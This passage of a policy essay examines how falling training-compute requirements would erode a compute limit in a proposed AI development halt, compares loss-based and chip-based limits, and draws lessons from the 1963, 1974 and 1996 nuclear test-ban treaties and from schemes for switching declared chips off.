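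Their runs were a hundred thousand times smaller than the MIRI limit. This matters because many improvements do little or even cause harm in a small run and help more as compute increases, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design saves about 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If this pattern is common, some of the methods that improved the largest models would be less useful to a developer working at 10^24 FLOP, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall more slowly as the runs got smaller. This is one of the better reasons to think a low limit might last longer than the headline rates suggest.

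### What OpenAI's loss figures measure

The usual estimates rely on public models, while the companies with the best methods publish little about them. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released some of the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI tested 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, after pre-training but before any post-training, and measured how well each model predicted a fixed set of OpenAI code it had not seen in training.

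The unit is log-perplexity. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then averages the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that OpenAI's newest model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year until February 2026 and by about 17% a year after that.

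Part of the improvement came from larger training runs, so g did not rise sevenfold. Nobody can separate that part from better methods and data without knowing how much compute each model took. METR puts the acceleration between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend, and finds a less clear acceleration in Anthropic's figures, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The ECI shows no matching change. METR's researchers suggest that this may be because benchmark scores also depend on how well a model uses a long answer to work through a problem.

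In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less alarming explanation for the steep part of the curve, which is that OpenAI was catching up on delayed progress. The post points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pre-training, and that its president described the model of about March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. This explanation seems at least as plausible as a permanent change of pace, and a few more models should be enough to tell which explanation is right.

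Pre-training loss also leaves out much of what matters to a halt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point difference is larger than the whole gain between Llama 2 70B and Phi-4. Much of it came from reinforcement learning, so an agreement that capped only pre-training would have allowed it.

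Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Better methods let a developer reach a given loss with less compute, but they don't change the loss itself, so a limit on loss would have the advantage in a halt of not needing regular lowering. The technical body could measure loss during a supervised run and stop the run when the model reached the limit.

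In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. A loss limit would ignore reinforcement learning, so companies would have a reason to do more of that instead. They could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Loss also depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens, which makes it hard to compare companies. Inspectors can only measure the loss of models they are given, so the limit would do nothing about training on hidden or unmonitored chips. It could supplement a compute limit in declared data centres, but not replace it.

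### When a capability fits under the limit

Suppose a capability needs C operations of training today and the legal limit is L. If g is again the factor by which the requirement falls each year, setting C/g^t equal to L and solving for t gives the time until the capability becomes legal to train:

t = ln(C/L)/ln(g)

If a capability now takes 5×10^26 FLOP to train and the limit is 10^24 FLOP, it takes 500 times the compute allowed. If the required compute falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will reach the limit in about 5.7 years (ln 500 / ln 3). At a factor of 10 a year, this will take 2.7 years, and at a factor of 60, 1.5 years.

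The 16-chip limit would have to shrink at the same rates, to 16/g^t chips after t years. The table gives the results, along with the time until a model with the same capability can be trained within the monitoring limit of 10^22 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Time to fit under 10^24 FLOP | Time to fit under 10^22 FLOP | Chip limit after one year | Chip limit after two years | Time until the chip limit is one H100 |
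|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 9.8 years | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 4.7 years | 1.6 | 0.16 | 1.2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 2.6 years | 0.27 | 0.004 | 8 months |

If nobody lowered the chip limit, the first column of times would also show when the owner of 16 unmonitored H100s could train a model with the capability in two years. A year later, that training would take eight months at g = 3, ten weeks at g = 10 and 12 days at g = 60.

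These dates depend much more on g than on C. If the capability needs 5×10^25 FLOP, ten times less than assumed, it fits under the limit about two years sooner at g = 3, one year sooner at g = 10 and seven months sooner at g = 60. The formula also assumes that the compute needed falls steadily. A new approach to AI that needed far less compute could bring the capability under the limit at once, while the dependence on scale that Davidson describes would make the fall take longer.

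Choosing which capability to put into the formula is harder. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, an open model, studied published security fixes and produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. If an ability like this took 10^25 FLOP to train, developers could train new models to have it without exceeding the limit after about two years at g = 3 or seven months at g = 60. But keeping it out of new models would achieve little, since anyone can already download GLM 5.3. The training limit matters mainly for abilities that no existing model has, and C is unknown for those.

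### Slowing the fall or lowering the limit

Governments can keep the limit fixed and restrict research to slow the fall in the computing needed to train a model of a given capability, or they can keep lowering the limit to match that fall. MIRI relies mainly on research restrictions, and Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would probably need some.

Restrictions on research would not have to stop all of it to be worthwhile. In the example above, cutting the yearly fall from tenfold to twofold would delay the capability from 2.7 years to 9. Because the time depends on the logarithm of the yearly fall, a modest reduction gains little when progress is very fast. Going from sixtyfold to thirtyfold would add less than four months.

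A ban on new methods would leave existing ones in use, and companies may have a stock of improvements they have not yet tried together. If gw is right, OpenAI's recent jump came from such a stock. Capability at 10^24 FLOP could therefore keep rising for some time after research stopped, as people combined old methods and reproduced good ideas that had previously stayed inside one company.

Better data is another way to get a more capable model from the same amount of computing. If Patel and Han's results hold for larger models, a rule that covered only algorithms would miss most of the gains. They suspect that careful data selection matters less as models grow, but a developer at a low limit is training a fairly small model, where selection should matter most. MIRI says its agreement would limit improvements in data quality "to some extent". That may be hard, because deciding which web pages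 to keep looks like ordinary data processing and much of it needs no AI chips.

Barnett raises further doubts about whether the restrictions would hold. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to track them. A state might not let inspectors into a secret research programme, or might be unable to prove that it had none. But few people can advance the best models, so a government that recruited many of them would have trouble hiding it. Interviewing those people is one way to check compliance, but it would help much less if AI systems could do the research.

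Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. Improving a dataset may be especially easy to automate, because a system can train small models on different versions and keep whichever works best. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt made this point about much of the past progress in data, and Patel and Han consider it compatible with their findings. Each of the small training runs could fall far below any limit. If a halt came after such systems were in wide use, it would have to restrict what people did with existing models to keep its training limit meaningful.

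If the restrictions failed, the technical body would have to lower the limits. If the limits fell tenfold each year, the threshold for the ban would drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in two years, so training that anyone may now do unannounced would be at the edge of the ban. Five months later, the ban would cover a repeat of AlphaFold 2. Work on narrow systems that needs no permission today would then need an exemption, and the technical body would have many more applications to judge.

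The hardware limit would become intrusive even sooner. A high-end gaming card such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 has about a sixth of an H100's 16-bit speed. Starting from 16 H100s, the limit would fall to the level of one such card in about four years at g = 3, two years at g = 10 and 13 months at g = 60. Long before that, the technical body would be asking for declarations from small laboratories and individuals, whose machines inspectors have almost no way of finding from outside. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible in the extreme case where a single consumer card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

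## Nuclear test bans and whether zero is easier to verify

Since a low limit is hard to enforce and needs regular tightening, negotiators might consider a limit of zero instead. Governments faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons tests, and agreed on a partial ban in 1963, a cap on their size in 1974 and a complete ban in 1996. Scher and colleagues cite the two earlier treaties as precedents for the MIRI draft.

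### From a partial ban to a complete one

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left underground tests legal because they were hard for other countries to detect. According to Ifft's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, President Kennedy settled for this treaty because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, resisted the on-site inspections a complete ban would have needed. The United States and the Soviet Union kept developing new warheads through underground tests.

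The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped the yield of underground tests at 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Ifft, deputy head of the US delegation, recalls that the State Department's representatives wanted a lower cap and the Defense Department's a higher one, and that the delegates left the decision to a summit of the US and Soviet leaders. The cap was a real constraint, since the Soviet Union had conducted at least 24 larger tests between 1972 and 1976, when the cap took effect.

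Measuring yields was harder than choosing the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains that seismologists estimate yield from the size of the waves an explosion sends through the ground. They had derived the conversion largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is on old, cold rock that transmits waves well, so the Nevada conversion would greatly overestimate Soviet yields.

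Even with a correction for geology, estimates at the time could be wrong by a factor of two. For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates would fall between 75 and 300, and about half would be over the limit. Combining n independent methods, each with random errors of up to a factor of two, reduces the factor to:

2^(1/√n)

Three methods would bring it down to about 1.5, for a range of 100 to 225 kilotons.

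If the United States had treated only estimates above 300 kilotons as clear violations, a Soviet test of 225 kilotons measured by a single method would have had about a 21% chance of producing such an estimate. Ten of these tests would have had a 90% chance of producing at least one, so repeated cheating would have been risky. But ten lawful tests at exactly 150 kilotons would also have had a 22% chance of producing at least one, so a single high estimate could not have proved a violation.

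In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best yield estimates above the cap, but the same methods put about as many American tests above it. The office considered the overall pattern consistent with Soviet compliance. According to Ifft, it is still not known whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the cap.

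The negotiators had foreseen some of this trouble and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They also agreed that each side would give the other data on its test sites and on the yields of past tests. But the data exchange depended on ratification, which took years, so from 1976 both countries observed the cap without the information they needed to check it.

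In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. Engineers ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed it, which gave a much more direct measure of the yield. New rules allowed this method for tests above 50 kilotons and on-site inspections for those above 35. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, more than 16 years after the two countries signed it.

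A limit on training compute should cause fewer arguments of this kind, at least in declared data centres. Inspectors can count the chips and record how long they run, and European regulators expect developers to estimate their compute to within 30%. A halt would still need an allowance for small breaches. Without one, a country that exceeded the limit by a few per cent by mistake could be accused of trying to build superintelligence.

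### The problem of peaceful explosions

The 1974 negotiators also had to decide how to treat nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. The Soviet Union conducted 124 of these, some to put out oil-well fires or excavate land, and the United States conducted 27. A civilian explosion could provide information useful for weapons, and nobody could reliably judge the intention behind it.

They solved this by classifying explosions by location instead of intention. Any explosion at a declared weapons site counted as a weapons test, and any elsewhere counted as peaceful. A companion treaty applied the same 150-kiloton cap to each peaceful explosion and limited a group of them to 1,500 kilotons in total.

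This worked because both kinds of explosion had the same individual cap, so a country gained little by misdescribing one. But if medical AI were exempt, a developer could use more compute by calling its model medical. Moving all the exempt work into special buildings wouldn't remove that incentive. The cap on groups of explosions is a more useful precedent, because an AI rule could similarly count successive post-training runs together.

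### How small a test monitors can detect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose. Even a limit of zero needs a definition, and the negotiating countries understood an explosion to be anything that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Experiments below that point are therefore lawful.

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty is not yet in force. By February 2026, 178 countries had ratified it, but nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it before it takes effect had not. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) notes that the US Senate declined to approve the treaty in 1999.

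The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of 307 monitoring stations and laboratories. According to the CTBTO (2026), the network can identify explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT, one three-hundredth of the 1974 cap.

A country could try to hide a larger test by decoupling it, which means setting it off in a big underground cavity that weakens the seismic waves. The largest recorded reduction is a factor of 70, in a salt dome, while in hard rock the factor is 20 to 40. But a suitable cavity is difficult to build in secret, and seismologists can also use regional stations. The US National Academies estimate that a country in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to keep even a fully decoupled test below 1 kiloton to have no more than a 10% chance of detection.

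Seismologists have long disagreed about whether seismic monitoring is good enough to verify a total test ban. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, argued that seismic networks could monitor a total ban even if a country took extreme measures to evade detection. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, an article from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that even extensive networks inside a country could not ensure that monitors identified every explosion. Both conclusions can be right because they apply different standards. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that some tests would always be too small to identify with confidence, but thought a total ban could still be worthwhile if its benefits outweighed the harm from any undetected tests.

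That harm depends on what a country can learn from a small test. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a National Academies finding that tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple, low-yield weapons. Tests between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton could help a country improve its more advanced designs. Undetectable tests are therefore useful, but much less so than the large tests the ban prevents.

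### The accusation against China

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. A US official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event there. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Another official said that China had used decoupling to hide its testing and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes.

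China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries.

The CTBTO had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the 500 tonnes at which it can identify a nuclear test, and said it could not determine their cause from its data. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a wave pattern that fits an explosion but can also come from an earthquake, especially when only one good station has recorded it. It said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. A 300-tonne test in a cavity in hard rock would have produced a signal like that of an ordinary explosion of only 7.5 to 15 tonnes.

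An on-site inspection might help in a case like this, but the CTBTO can't order one until the treaty enters into force. A country can also obstruct remote monitoring. In 2020 the US State Department complained that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*.

### What a limit of zero simplifies

*Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* explains that enforcing a yield limit requires monitors to detect an event, identify it as an explosion and estimate its yield. At 150 kilotons, detection and identification were easy, but estimating the yield was "remarkably contentious".

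Under a total ban, any confirmed nuclear explosion is a violation, whatever its yield. But detection and identification are harder, because monitors have to look for very small explosions, which may be undetectable or easy to confuse with minor earthquakes and quarry blasts. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union argued about the size of explosions that everybody knew had happened, whereas the argument in 2026 is about whether there was a nuclear explosion at all.

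The total ban still greatly reduced the largest test a country could expect to get away with, from somewhat over 150 kilotons to less than 1. Much of that reduction came from lowering the limit, so a 1-kiloton cap would have achieved a good part of it. But unlike a total ban, such a cap would have allowed both countries to keep testing and required monitors to measure many small explosions, whose yields are especially uncertain.

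For AI, the closest equivalent to the 1996 treaty would be a ban on all training that still allowed inference. Any training that inspectors found in a data centre would be a violation, so they would not have to add up its operations or check whether anyone had approved it. But they would still have to tell training from inference on chips that can do both. An agreement could avoid this only by banning all computing on those chips.

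### Switching off the chips

As a fallback in the MIRI draft, if the technical body decides that its methods can't give enough assurance about a group of chips, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Barnett describes a similar last resort, in which states disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the chips have no power.

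The checks would be fairly simple. Inspectors could disconnect the power cables, seal the connections and watch them with cameras. They could also meter the building's electricity. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, including cooling, a training run of 10^24 FLOP on H100s takes about 281 megawatt-hours. Completing that run in one week would add an average of 1.7 megawatts to the building's load, which should be little more than lighting and security equipment when the chips are off.

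If inspectors only had to verify that chips were shut down, they wouldn't have to judge what kind of work the chips were doing. They wouldn't need to rerun samples, inspect a company's model weights, read anybody's conversations or decide whether a medical model was narrow enough for an exemption. A military data centre might accept inspectors who checked only its power more readily than ones who wanted to know what it was computing, although it would have to stop its ordinary work too.

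Shutting down declared chips would leave the problem of undeclared chips almost unchanged. The owners of undeclared chips could complete a banned run whether or not the declared chips were on. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If governments switched off 99% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, about 200,000 would remain, far more than a banned run needs.

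A limit of zero wouldn't make violations involving these chips much easier to prosecute either, because the MIRI draft already treats any undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents as a violation. Inspectors who find one don't have to prove what it was doing. A zero limit would extend the ban only to clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer, which are the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues compare search methods and don't rate any as even somewhat useful for locating a single H100.

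Shutdown could make hidden chips more common. Under the draft, an owner who declares a cluster can keep earning money from it. If declared chips had to stay off, owners would have much more reason to hide them, and governments would have more reason to keep a secret reserve. However, inspectors would need less time for declared buildings and could spend more time searching for hidden chips. It is hard to know which effect would be larger, but the effect on owners seems more serious in the first months, when an accurate register depends heavily on their cooperation.

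Switching chips off also does little to delay a country that openly leaves the agreement. It could expel the inspectors and restore the power, and 100,000 H100s would then need less than three hours to perform 10^24 FLOP. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries much more time to respond. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding the necessary infrastructure might take a country a decade or more.

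### Why the MIRI draft keeps chips running

If every declared AI chip were off, chatbots, coding assistants and other services that depend on those chips would stop. People could still run small models on their own computers, but a hospital or business that relied on a large model in a data centre would lose it. Scientists who used the same chips for other calculations would have to stop or find different hardware.

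The shutdown would also slow AI safety research. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt only after researchers have had years of success at solving alignment problems, which concern getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Much of that work involves experiments on existing models, so researchers limited to small clusters might need far longer to meet the conditions for ending the halt.

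Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan may be too risky because it lets chips continue to exist. They chose it to balance effectiveness against political support and to preserve the benefits of existing models. They think governments can track the chips and verify their use, so they don't believe the extra time gained from a total shutdown clearly outweighs its drawbacks. They warn that their plan would probably be sufficient only if governments adopted it soon.

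The argument for keeping chips running is weaker now than when it was first made, because it assumes that existing models are safe to use. If one turned out to be dangerous, a shutdown would stop people from running it in declared data centres, though they could still run it on hidden chips.

A temporary or partial shutdown would cost much less than a permanent, worldwide one. Governments could keep a data centre off for the few days or weeks inspectors need to install cameras and slower cables, then let it reopen. They could also limit longer shutdowns to buildings whose owners refused closer monitoring. The draft's fallback allows both. These limited shutdowns seem better than shutting down every data centre, since most owners could get their chips running again by cooperating.

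### Where the comparison fails

A complete ban on nuclear tests required countries to give up very little of civilian value. The Soviet Union had ambitious plans for peaceful explosions, but both it and the United States had largely lost interest in large ones by the time they finished the treaty to regulate them. AI chips have many civilian uses that people already depend on, so a limit of zero would require countries to give up much more for computing than it did for testing.

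A nuclear test is also a single event that sends a signal through the Earth. In 1985, instruments in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet explosion of only a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. Computing is continuous and produces no comparable signal. A developer can pause a training run, divide it among several buildings or spread it over many months, so inspectors need records of what the chips have done over time. Because training is slower, inspectors may be able to stop a run before it finishes, while a nuclear test is over almost as soon as it begins.

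A fixed amount of training compute also becomes more dangerous as methods improve, because it produces more capable models, whereas a 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy today as it did in 1974. Test-ban monitors can therefore tolerate a fixed detection limit more easily than AI inspectors can.

The greatest difference is how much harm one undetected violation could do. A country that secretly tests a small nuclear weapon learns something useful, but other countries can still deter it with their own weapons. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence could cause human extinction, so they can't tolerate missed violations as readily as supporters of a test ban can. Their fear is a reason to want stricter rules than the nuclear treaties contain, but it applies most strongly to hidden projects, which shutting down declared chips would do little to prevent.
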